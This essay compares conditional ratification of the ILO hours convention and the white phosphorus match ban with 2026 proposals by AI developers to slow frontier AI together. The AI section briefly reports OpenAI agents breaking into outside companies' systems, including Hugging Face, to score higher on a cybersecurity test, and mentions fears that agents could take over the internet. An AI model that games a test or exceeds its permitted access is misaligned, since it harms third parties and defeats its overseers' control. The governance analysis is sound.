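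Steel-Maitland gave two reasons in 1929. The first was that parts of the text were vague enough to allow a lax reading that would make ratification worthless. The second was that Britain could not legally ratify without upsetting arrangements that its workers liked. Some factories, for instance, had moved to a five-day, 47-hour week. That averages nine hours and 24 minutes a day, which exceeds the convention's nine-hour limit even though the weekly total is under 48. The government's lawyers had also advised that the railway clause in Shaw's bill would breach the convention.

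These legal difficulties were real. Shaw himself admitted he had once thought it highly doubtful that the railway agreement could fit the convention. An official inquiry into British trade, the Balfour Committee, supported a revised convention but advised against ratifying the existing one unconditionally. It also reported that the railway unions feared for their agreement.

But Britain could have passed a 48-hour law with whatever exceptions it wanted and left ratification for later, as Shaw pointed out. Instead, Parliament lengthened the working day in coal mines in 1926, and one Liberal member said the government had justified this by pointing to conditions in Poland. Many employers did not want any law on hours. "We do not want State control," one Conservative told the Commons in 1927, adding that workers already got the same benefits by negotiation.

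The figures also make it hard to believe that Britain simply feared being undercut. Nearly 93 per cent of British workers already had a week of 48 hours or less, according to a pamphlet that employers circulated against ratification. Britain had little left to give up, and it stood to gain if the convention held Germany and France to the same hours. The Balfour Committee argued that an international standard would help British industry compete.

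Distrust of its rivals explains Britain's reluctance to ratify better than fear of the rule itself. Britain risked giving up its flexibility in return for promises that its rivals might not keep. A French deputy, quoted in the 1929 debate, complained that exceptions had turned his country's eight-hour law into a nine-hour day. But the British were not very strict either. A Labour member pointed out that they mocked France for allowing 200 hours of overtime a year, while the British engineering agreement allowed 30 a month, or 360 a year.

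The conditional ratifications made the distrust worse. When the French minister promised not to change French law, Steel-Maitland took him to mean that France would ratify and carry on as before. The minister had to explain to the French parliament that his promise covered only the period before Britain and Germany ratified.

Ministers hardly mentioned competition in 1921. It became important later, mainly through doubts about how rival countries would interpret and enforce the convention. Employers' wish to keep working hours out of the law probably mattered at least as much.

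### The states that did not wait

By 1926 Belgium had changed its mind. Soudan wrote that each country was waiting for its neighbour and that somebody had to break the vicious circle. His committee argued that workers everywhere saw the eight-hour day as theirs, so no industrial country could abolish it. It predicted that others would follow if Belgium ratified. The Auckland Star's *Labour Conference* (1926) reported that the Chamber of Deputies agreed by 111 votes to 3. Belgium ratified unconditionally that September.

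The prediction was largely wrong. France ratified the next year, but only conditionally, and Luxembourg and Portugal followed in 1928. None of the four competitors that Belgium was watching in 1921 ever became bound by the convention.

The feared ruin does not seem to have happened either. Belgium could have given notice to withdraw from the convention as early as June 1931, in the middle of the Depression, but it was still on the list of unconditional ratifications in 1938. This is weak evidence of what the eight-hour day cost Belgian exporters, because they had been under a stricter national law since 1921, and ratification only removed the freedom to relax that law.

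India made a bigger change, because its working hours had been longer. In 1926 a British member of parliament complained that India alone had honoured its signature in Washington and was facing "extraordinary competition" as a result (Hansard, 1926). He was exaggerating, because several other states had ratified by then. India nevertheless stayed in the convention, and *Ratification for India*, a list from the VVGNLI, an Indian government labour institute, still shows it as in force.

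### Ratifications since the deadlock

The number of ratifications kept rising, but the industrial powers remained deadlocked. In November 1929 there were 14 ratifications, five of which were conditional and had not taken effect (Hansard, 1929). By March 1938 there were 22, including the same four conditional ones as in 1928. By 2013 there were 52, from just over a quarter of the ILO's members. The convention bound 47 of these states, because New Zealand had withdrawn from it in 1989 and the ratifications of Austria, France, Italy and Latvia were still conditional. Most countries that ratified after 1938 were developing countries. Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States had not ratified.

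Even an unconditional ratification did not always produce a lasting law. Canada ratified the convention in 1935 and passed an act to apply it. Two years later the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, struck down the act because hours of work were a matter for the provinces, but Canada stayed on the list of ratifying states.

The ILO's later attempts to shorten the working week did worse. A 1935 convention asked states to approve the principle of a forty-hour week, and it has about 15 ratifications. Two more conventions, which applied the forty-hour week to public works in 1936 and textiles in 1937, have no ratifications and so never took effect.

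Fear of competition could easily explain the failure in textiles, one of the most heavily traded industries of the time, but it explains the failure in public works less well. A government that builds a road does not lose the order to a foreign rival, though shorter hours may make the road more expensive. States may have thought that a forty-hour week cost too much, whatever their competitors did.

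### Why the eight-hour day spread anyway

Much of the shift to an eight-hour day came before the convention. Soudan lists eight-hour laws in Finland in 1917, in Czechoslovakia and Luxembourg in 1918, and in Spain, France, Norway and Switzerland in the first seven months of 1919. In late November, the delegates in Washington voted on an international version of a rule that many of their parliaments had just passed.

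Unions had won much of this themselves. A Labour member who belonged to the steelworkers' union said the union had offered before the war to move one group of workers to eight-hour shifts at no cost to employers, who refused. In 1919 it demanded the eight-hour day and got it, with joint committees to sort out difficulties in each works. By 1921, collective agreements for a 48-hour week covered 10 to 12 million British workers, or 70 to 80 per cent of everyone employed. Britain had no general eight-hour law, and its government did not intend to ratify the convention as it stood.

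Shorter hours also cost some employers less than they had expected. A Conservative member from Sunderland recalled that a local shipbuilder and an engineering firm had tried the eight-hour day for a year and found it "an abundant success". He spoke for the chambers of commerce, which opposed ratification, so he had no reason to make the convention look good.

The gains were not secure. In December 1923 Germany, then in a severe crisis, let collective agreements and arbitrators extend the working day. A union survey found that about half of industrial workers were soon working one or two hours longer. Unions then won back the eight-hour day in many agreements, and in 1925 the government restored three-shift working in part of industry. In Switzerland, voters overwhelmingly rejected a law for a 54-hour week. Both countries stopped the retreat from shorter hours without being bound by a treaty,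 since neither had ratified the convention.

The next reduction did not depend on a treaty either. The United States never ratified the 1919 convention or the forty-hour one. Its Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 required many employers to pay extra for work beyond 44 hours a week, and beyond 40 from 1940, but did not forbid longer weeks.

The ILO estimates that about a third of the world's workers still worked more than 48 hours a week in 2019. The comparison with the convention is rough, because the estimate includes farmers, shopkeepers and others the convention never covered. But it shows that a standard can spread widely in law and collective agreements without reaching a large part of the workforce.

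The convention therefore probably had little effect on hours in the industrial countries. Most had the eight-hour day before they decided whether to ratify, and the conditional ratifications never bound the states that made them. The convention may have made it harder to return to longer hours. It gave unions an agreed standard to appeal to, and when Steel-Maitland opened the London talks he said that doing nothing might lead to "a retrograde movement as a result of international competition". But the German and Swiss cases suggest that domestic pressure could have the same effect.

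India is the most likely exception. It had no eight-hour movement to match Europe's, and Barnes told the Commons in 1921 that India had accepted the 60-hour week recommended in Washington. The convention probably did help to shorten India's legal working week, though the country was under British rule and its new limit was still 12 hours above the general standard.

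## Proposals to slow frontier AI if rivals do the same

France and Italy accepted the eight-hour convention on condition that their main competitors did too, and it never bound them. In 2026 the leaders of several frontier AI developers made similar offers. They said AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up and the industry should slow down together, which they called pacing. Their proposals differed on who should act first, and most were vaguer than the French and Italian conditions about which rivals had to join.

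### The summer proposals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a June report that a real slowdown would need several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, "agreeing to stop under the same conditions". Each would also need a way to verify that the others had stopped. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this an extremely complex process of arms control. No company would have to stop first under such a plan, but any important company that stayed out could block it.

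Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also wanted governments to act. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, proposed requiring frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* said that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" and that democratic governments should make the rules.

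A group of OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a developer could stop training without waiting for its rivals to do the same, at least briefly.

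On 28 July employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

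Support varied between companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an early count in which the signers made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. Elon Musk's AI company was notably absent. Mowshowitz stresses that the signers wanted to prepare the option of slowing down, not to slow down now. Employees can't bind their employers, so the statement left it to the US government to act first.

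### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research.

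His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
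- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Amodei called on governments to require its rivals to do the same. The other two steps depend on others.

The responses came within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In these remarks, none of the three gave a date or a rate of progress he would accept.

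Altman was more specific about the evaluators and said OpenAI would accept them too. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

### The ladder of government agreements

Amodei arranged the possible agreements between governments by difficulty. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe four levels.

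The easiest proposal to agree on is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or letting users make them. A government gives up little by agreeing and has its own reasons to want the ban. Under the adoption model, many countries should therefore be willing to agree whatever their rivals do.

The next proposal is to test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, perhaps through a global standards body. Testing takes time and money, and governments would have to trust each other's tests. But a country could still build models as capable as it liked.

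A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement is harder, because it restrains the capability itself. Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make AI much safer. He compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison helps explain why rivals might agree to a limit, but it is less helpful in showing how they would verify compliance. Inspectors could count missiles, but to enforce a speed limit on research they would have to judge how much of a company's progress came from its own AI.

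The most far-reaching proposal is full pacing, or even a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development. A country that cheated could gain the most under this proposal, so each would need the strongest assurance that the others were complying.

Each level could be useful without the ones above it, but if governments agreed only on biological weapons, the race that worries Amodei would continue.

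### What the companies promised to do alone

The clearest unilateral promise concerns the evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with them. He also outlines a law that would require developers to assess their risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit the evaluators. The law would also limit how far and how fast AI could improve itself, and set a pace for frontier development as a whole. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

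Access for evaluators could make a later promise to slow down more believable, though it does not slow anything down by itself. A major reason Britain stayed out of the hours convention was that it distrusted how its rivals would apply it. No outsider checked how long people really worked in French railway offices, for example. Evaluators inside an AI company could settle similar doubts if they are allowed to tell its rivals or a government what they find.

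For now, the companies control the arrangement. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Huamani and Chan, said that until the commitments are firm and public, outside auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Amodei wants legislation partly for this reason.

He does not promise to pause alone. In the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely.

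### Perplexity as a yardstick

A shared limit needs a shared measure. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a test text has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

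log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Better prediction lowers the score, so developers would limit capability by agreeing not to go below a certain score.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

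Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this company policy on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same name, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair if developers can move each limit when they reach it, but too harsh if the safeguards are hard to demonstrate.

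OpenAI published its own scores without waiting for its rivals, and Pachocki acknowledged that this would give them a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

Scores are hard to compare between companies because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the sum in the formula is 100 for both, ignoring the minus sign. One company splits the passage into 125 tokens, so its model scores 0.80, while the other splits it into 160, so its model scores 0.63. Under a limit of 0.70, only the second company would have to stop. Davidmanheim says this would affect Anthropic, which uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI.

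Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that distortion. But the companies would still need a test text that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI measured its published scores on its own code.

Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to reason and carry out tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have done little to slow OpenAI in those years.

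Perplexity would not measure that later training, so a limit on perplexity alone could also push developers to do more of it. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of what models can do, though Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that the company had not named a specific alternative.

Perplexity still has an advantage over the obvious alternative, a limit on computing power. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, a member of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wrote that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity would detect at least the part of those gains that improves prediction, which a limit on computing power alone would miss. The other measurements Pachocki wants to use could cover some of what perplexity misses.

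### Competitor clauses in company safety policies

The developers had already taken their rivals into account in their own safety policies. They revise these policies often, so the versions below may not be the latest.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

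Google DeepMind made a broader exception in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of what others did from what it recommended for the whole industry.

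Conditional ratification allowed France to wait until its rivals were bound before applying the hours convention. Under OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's older one, the companies instead apply their safeguards first and may relax them if rivals do not follow. This is better for safety at the start, because the safeguards are in place while the companies wait for rivals to act. But it gives rivals less assurance, since each company judges for itself when the exception applies. Belgium wanted similar freedom in 1921, when it passed an eight-hour law but would not promise to keep it.

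### How the offers compare with conditional ratification

| Offer | Who else must take part | What triggers action | How others would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1927 | Britain and Germany | Both ratify | A public register of ratifications |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Several leading developers in several countries | Conditions that are the same for all | Each can verify that the others have stopped |
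| Employees' statement, July 2026 | The US government and international partners | A future need to slow down | Tools not yet built |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Developers in democracies, then other governments | An agreement on standards and limits | Embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Other frontier developers | A capability limit reached without sufficient safeguards | Perplexity and other measurements |

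France named the countries whose ratification it was waiting for. The AI proposals mostly describe a group, such as frontier developers in democracies, without making clear who belongs to it. Requiring Meta to join would let Zuckerberg block the agreement, but without that requirement the others must accept that Meta may catch up while they slow down.

The French trigger was also easier to recognise, because a state has either ratified a treaty or not. Slowing down is a matter of degree, and a company could claim to have done it after delaying one model by a month. Pachocki's proposal comes closest to a usable trigger, because it would combine a number with a milestone for moving on. But he has described only when a developer should stop, not how many others must agree before the limit binds anyone.

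None of these conditions, as worded, came with a deadline. France's condition had none either, and it was still unmet in 2013. Delay may do more damage in AI, because a capability limit is of little use once several developers have passed it, whereas the eight-hour day was as useful in 1930 as in 1920.

The AI proposals have stronger verification than the hours convention did, at least on paper. The register of ratifications showed which states had accepted the convention, but not how long people worked in their factories. Anthropic and Amodei both include checks on actual conduct in their proposals. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary promise at any time, while a state that ratified the hours convention was bound for years.

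### Rules written by a few companies

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful developers in one country would set the standards and pace for everyone. He particularly disliked Amodei's idea that the US government should exempt them from competition law. He said rules for such an important technology should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Developers may need a waiver because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

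In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might benefit from rules that preserved the current ranking.

OpenAI has a partial answer, since it has asked for mandatory national requirements and does not want companies to decide the pace alone. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out that position three days before Amodei's essay. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* from the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how much the form matters. It describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities:

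- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- They agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests all their models, and everyone pauses if any model fails.
- The law requires the tests and the pause.

The paper names competition law as a particular obstacle. A legal requirement should largely avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying the state rather than making a private agreement. It would also partly answer Gomez's objection, though large developers could still lobby over what it required. When the ILO adopts a convention, employers cast only a quarter of the votes. Nobody has proposed a comparable balance for standards that AI developers might agree among themselves.

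### The White House and China

The developers want government help, but the Trump administration has been reluctant to give it. The administration has favoured light regulation to keep American companies ahead of China, and Huamani and Chan list the president's opposition among the main obstacles to a slowdown. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that the necessary cooperation between companies and countries was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

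By November, a White House accord with the developers had endorsed steps similar to Amodei's. The United States and China had also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither the accord nor the hotline involves an agreement to slow AI development.

Competition from China also limits how far American companies can slow down together. In September Amodei wrote that if they slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. By his own reasoning, coordination among democracies can safely gain the year or two he hopes for only if the American lead is at least that long. Otherwise China would have to slow down too, and Berkowitz found no sign of a similar change in attitude there.

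Amodei proposes starting with agreements that require each side to give up little, while keeping controls on exports to China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests that the two governments use their existing talks to prepare ways of verifying an agreement before they need one. Such preparation could help a government that would slow down if it trusted its rival to do the same, though it would not persuade one that wants to win the race.

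### Conditions as an excuse

Some critics say the companies could stop now if they meant what they said. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported this complaint about the July statement, along with accusations of virtue signalling and naivety about China, and found some merit in all of them. In September David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

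OpenAI's plans give the critics some evidence. The blog post in which Altman and Pachocki supported slowing down when needed also listed building an automated AI researcher as a core goal, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* points out.

A developer can sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to go first. If it stopped while its rivals continued, it might lose its influence and delay dangerous models very little. It is in the same position as the waiting country in the adoption model, which loses by acting alone but gains if its rivals act too.

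An insincere company would make the same offer. French employers stopped opposing the hours convention once ratification was conditional, because it no longer cost them anything. An offer to slow down likewise requires no sacrifice while Meta refuses to join and China shows no interest. Actions that do require a sacrifice are therefore better evidence of the companies' intentions. Publishing scores that help competitors and admitting outside evaluators are both some evidence, but neither company has yet committed to a slower rate of progress that would take effect once named rivals accepted it.

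## Workplace dangers: the ban on white phosphorus and the broader safety conventions

In 1906 Britain made an offer much like those of the AI developers. It would ban matches made with white phosphorus, a poison that destroyed match workers' jaws, but only if every other country that exported such matches did the same. Two years later it went ahead with the ban without waiting for the others. Most of the ILO's later conventions on workplace dangers call for employers to manage a risk rather than give up a product, which makes compliance much harder to check.

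### The disease and the 1906 treaty

The French chemist Charles Sauria put white phosphorus into matches in 1830 to get rid of the smell of an earlier recipe, according to *The End of Poisonous Matches* (1998), an article in RMS Bulletin, a magazine for matchbook collectors. In the factories, its fumes caused phosphorus necrosis, or "phossy jaw". The poison typically entered through a decayed tooth and killed the bone around it, which could disfigure workers for life or kill them. Outside the factories, one pack of matches contained enough phosphorus to kill a person, and children who sucked the matches could be poisoned. Governments therefore had reasons to ban the matches besides protecting match workers.

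Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed a treaty against white phosphorus matches in Berne on 26 September 1906. The text, reprinted in the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention* (1909), states the rule in one sentence: each state must prohibit the manufacture, import and sale of these matches. Unlike the hours convention, the treaty had no exceptions for busy seasons, emergencies or poorer countries, but it applied to colonies only if the ruling country gave notice for them.

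The treaty gave manufacturers time to switch from white phosphorus. For states that ratified by the end of 1908, it took effect at the start of 1912. A state that joined later had five years from joining. Governments also had to send each other their laws on white phosphorus matches and any reports on how they applied those laws.

Leaving the white phosphorus convention was fairly easy. From about the start of 1914, any state could withdraw with a year's notice, whereas the hours convention bound its members for at least ten years. Yet the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, which lists the parties and their dates, records no withdrawals. Once factories had switched to another recipe and shops had stopped selling the old matches, a government had little to gain by allowing them again.

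### Britain's condition

The British delegates in Berne did not sign. In Hansard (1906), Home Secretary Herbert Gladstone confirmed that the government had told them not to, and promised to publish its reasons. The following April, a member of the House of Lords explained in Hansard (1907) that Britain would sign only if every other country that exported the matches did so too. This condition was even more demanding than those France and Italy later set for the hours convention, because any exporter, however small, could keep Britain out by refusing to sign.

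British match makers faced the kind of competition that the condition was meant to prevent. In March 1908 a member of parliament asked about matches from Norway and Sweden. Gladstone replied that both countries had banned the sale of white phosphorus matches at home but still let factories make them for export (Hansard, 1908). The bans protected customers in those countries but left the factory workers exposed. Another member suggested a tariff on foreign matches.

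Britain may also have thought it did not need a ban, since it already regulated the factories. According to Gladstone's figures in Hansard (1908), ten British firms still used white phosphorus in December 1908. Over five years, one had five cases of necrosis and the other nine had none. But Gladstone said that this had taken "an elaborate and costly system of regulation", and that recent events had shown the system could not remove the risk entirely.

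That made a ban look cheaper. Manufacturers would have had to spend some money to adopt it, but they and the government would have saved the cost of the old precautions.

The government introduced a bill in 1908, and its spokesman in the Lords traced the bill's origin to the Berne conference (Hansard, 1908). This is good evidence that the treaty influenced British law before Britain had accepted it. The *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act 1908* became law on 21 December and prohibited the manufacture, sale and import of white phosphorus matches (Irish Statute Book, 1908). Britain joined the treaty a week later.

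Britain's original condition was far from being met. Austria, Belgium, Japan, Norway and Sweden had not joined the treaty, and Russia never did. But the import ban gave British manufacturers much of the protection that the condition would have given them. They no longer had to compete at home with imported white phosphorus matches, whichever countries stayed out of the treaty, though they could still lose sales in other markets.

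One opponent of the bill pointed out in Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill* that the manufacturers had agreed to it. He expected them to form a large trust, protected by the import ban, and raise their prices. He also thought necrosis was already preventable, which Gladstone's figures only partly support. But his worry about prices was reasonable, because the import ban that made the bill acceptable to manufacturers also reduced the competition they faced.

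The import ban also made staying out of the treaty less attractive. Each new member closed its market to white phosphorus matches, so countries outside it had fewer places to sell them.

### From Europe to America and Asia

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 1906 | Seven European states sign the treaty |
| November 1907 to December 1908 | Luxembourg, Switzerland, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and France ratify, in that order |
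| December 1908 | Britain passes its ban and joins |
| October 1909 to December 1910 | Spain, Italy and South Africa join |
| January 1911 | An American company gives up its patent on a safer match |
| April 1912 | The United States passes a tax on white phosphorus matches |
| July to September 1914 | Norway and Canada join |
| Late 1919 | The ILO recommends that all its members join, and Australia and India do so on 30 December |
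| April 1920 | Sweden joins |
| October 1921 | Japan joins |
| December 1923 | China joins |

The United States never joined the white phosphorus convention. The Diamond Match Company held the American patent on a match that used phosphorus sesquisulphide, a much less poisonous compound. President Taft publicly asked the company to give up the patent, and it did so on 28 January 1911, as the RMS Bulletin recounts. In April 1912 Congress passed a tax on white phosphorus matches high enough to end their production.

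Congress probably used a tax because it was unclear whether the Constitution allowed it to forbid manufacture inside a state. The rules in *White Phosphorus Matches*, a chapter from a collection of American tax laws, required manufacturers to register, keep books, post bonds and put a tax stamp on their packages. The act also banned imports and exports, so American factories could not keep making the matches for foreign buyers the way Norwegian and Swedish factories had.

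The treaty spread quickly again after the First World War. In 1919 the ILO's first conference adopted a non-binding recommendation urging members to join it. The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) said this had given the treaty "a great fillip". Going by the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database, 11 states had joined before the war began, and 12 more joined between December 1919 and December 1923.

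Some of those 12 would probably have joined without the ILO. Czechoslovakia, Estonia, Finland and Poland had only just become independent, and the war had interrupted diplomacy for everyone else. But Australia and India joined within weeks of the conference, and the recommendation is the most likely reason for the timing. The five-year delay still applied, so China's obligations did not begin until December 1928, more than 22 years after the Berne meeting.

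### Which explanations fit the dates

The safer substitute was probably essential, because few governments would have banned a cheap household product with nothing to replace it. The peer who criticised Britain's position in 1907 argued that a whole country could do without white phosphorus, since several had just agreed to. But the release of the American patent in January 1911 cannot explain why the treaty succeeded in Europe, because all seven signatories and Britain had already joined. The release does fit the timing in the United States, where Congress acted soon after every manufacturer became free to use the safer recipe.

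Earlier national bans help to explain how the treaty began. Denmark had banned white phosphorus matches in 1874, and Switzerland and the Netherlands had done so around the turn of the century. These three were among the first five states to ratify. They had already made most of the changes the treaty required, and they stood to gain if their neighbours adopted it. In the adoption model they were willing countries. The eight-hour convention also had supporters with national laws already in place, such as Belgium, but Belgium's ratification in 1926 did not lead the large industrial states to ratify.

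The import ban best explains Britain's change of policy. Britain had insisted that all exporters join the convention, but two years later it joined without several of them, having passed a law that kept their white phosphorus matches out. The rising cost of regulation and the new cases of necrosis may also have mattered.

The order in which exporters joined is harder to interpret. Norway waited until 1914 and Sweden until 1920, perhaps because both wanted to keep selling abroad for as long as they could. They may have finally joined because their markets were closing. Japan, which sold matches across Asia, joined 22 months after India. Closing markets could explain that too, but Japan was responding to the same ILO recommendation as India, so the dates don't show whether the loss of markets also influenced its decision.

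Two other advantages did not change over time, so the dates are little help in judging their effect. Britain had only ten firms to deal with, which made it practical to negotiate with all of them and inspect each factory. Violations could also be detected in the product itself. A chemist could test a match from a shop or a ship's cargo without seeing the factory that made it, and a rival manufacturer could do the same and report the result. Working hours cannot be checked this way, because a bolt of cloth does not show whether the weaver worked eight hours or eleven.

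The best way to judge these advantages is to look at conventions that lacked them.

### White lead: a ban on one use

White lead, a common pigment in house paint, poisoned painters. In 1921 the ILO adopted a convention to stop its use in painting the inside of buildings. Like the phosphorus treaty, the convention names a substance, but it does not ban making, importing or selling white lead, and painters may still use it outdoors. The text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1949) also exempts artistic painting and fine lining, and allows white pigments that contain up to 2 per cent lead.

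These differences make the rule harder to enforce. An inspector can test a painted wall for white lead, just as a customs officer can test a match for white phosphorus, but there are far more walls to inspect than ports. White lead on sale in a shop isn't evidence of a violation either, because the buyer may intend to paint a fence.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning the use of white lead in painting* lists 63 current parties, about a third of the ILO's members. Britain, China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States are not among them. Fewer governments chose to join than this total suggests, because 22 of the parties were once under French rule and took over France's obligations when they became independent.

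Early progress in national law was slow. In August 1925, the British home secretary told parliament that he knew of four countries that had ratified the convention and taken steps to apply it: Austria, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Sweden (Hansard, *Lead Paint Convention*). Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia and Spain had also ratified by then, so either his information was out of date or the latter four had not yet changed their laws.

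Foreign competition is a poor explanation for the refusals. Matches could be exported, but houses had to be painted on site, so builders in every country competed mostly with local rivals under the same national rules. Even without foreign rivals, companies that made lead pigments had an obvious reason to resist the convention, and builders who thought white lead lasted longer may have resisted too.

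### Asbestos: some bans and a great deal of management

The ILO's 1986 convention on asbestos bans crocidolite, or blue asbestos, and the spraying of any form of asbestos, though governments may allow exceptions where alternatives are not reasonably practicable (ILO, 1986). For other uses, it requires governments to set exposure limits and employers to measure the dust in the air, keep records and reduce exposure as far as they reasonably can. Governments must also require substitutes, or ban particular uses, where this is necessary for workers' health and technically practicable.

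A state could ratify the asbestos convention and keep mining asbestos. Brazil, Canada, Kazakhstan, Russia and Zimbabwe, which have all been large producers at some point, ratified it. A complete ban would probably have kept most of them out. Even so, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning safety in the use of asbestos* listed only 34 parties in June 2026, though it omits at least one, Montenegro.

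Many countries have since gone further than the convention and banned all asbestos. Some of them, including Britain and France, never ratified it, although some of the main producers did. Ratification is therefore an unreliable measure of how strict a country's asbestos policy is.

Deaths don't quickly show whether the convention works either, because asbestos cancers usually appear decades after a worker breathes the dust. Deaths today mostly reflect the rules of the last century. Necrosis was much easier to trace because it was a distinctive disease that mainly affected match workers, so Gladstone could count five cases and attribute them all to one firm.

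### General duties to keep workplaces safe

The ILO also has conventions that cover workplace dangers in general. The most important is the *Convention concerning Occupational Safety and Health and the Working Environment* (No. 155, 1981). It requires each state to "formulate, implement and periodically review a coherent national policy" on safety and health, in consultation with employers and workers. It also requires inspection, and makes employers keep workplaces safe so far as is reasonably practicable.

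Convention No. 187 of 2006 is looser and sets no limits for any particular danger. It calls for governments to improve safety step by step through a national policy, a national system of laws and inspection, and a national programme with targets.

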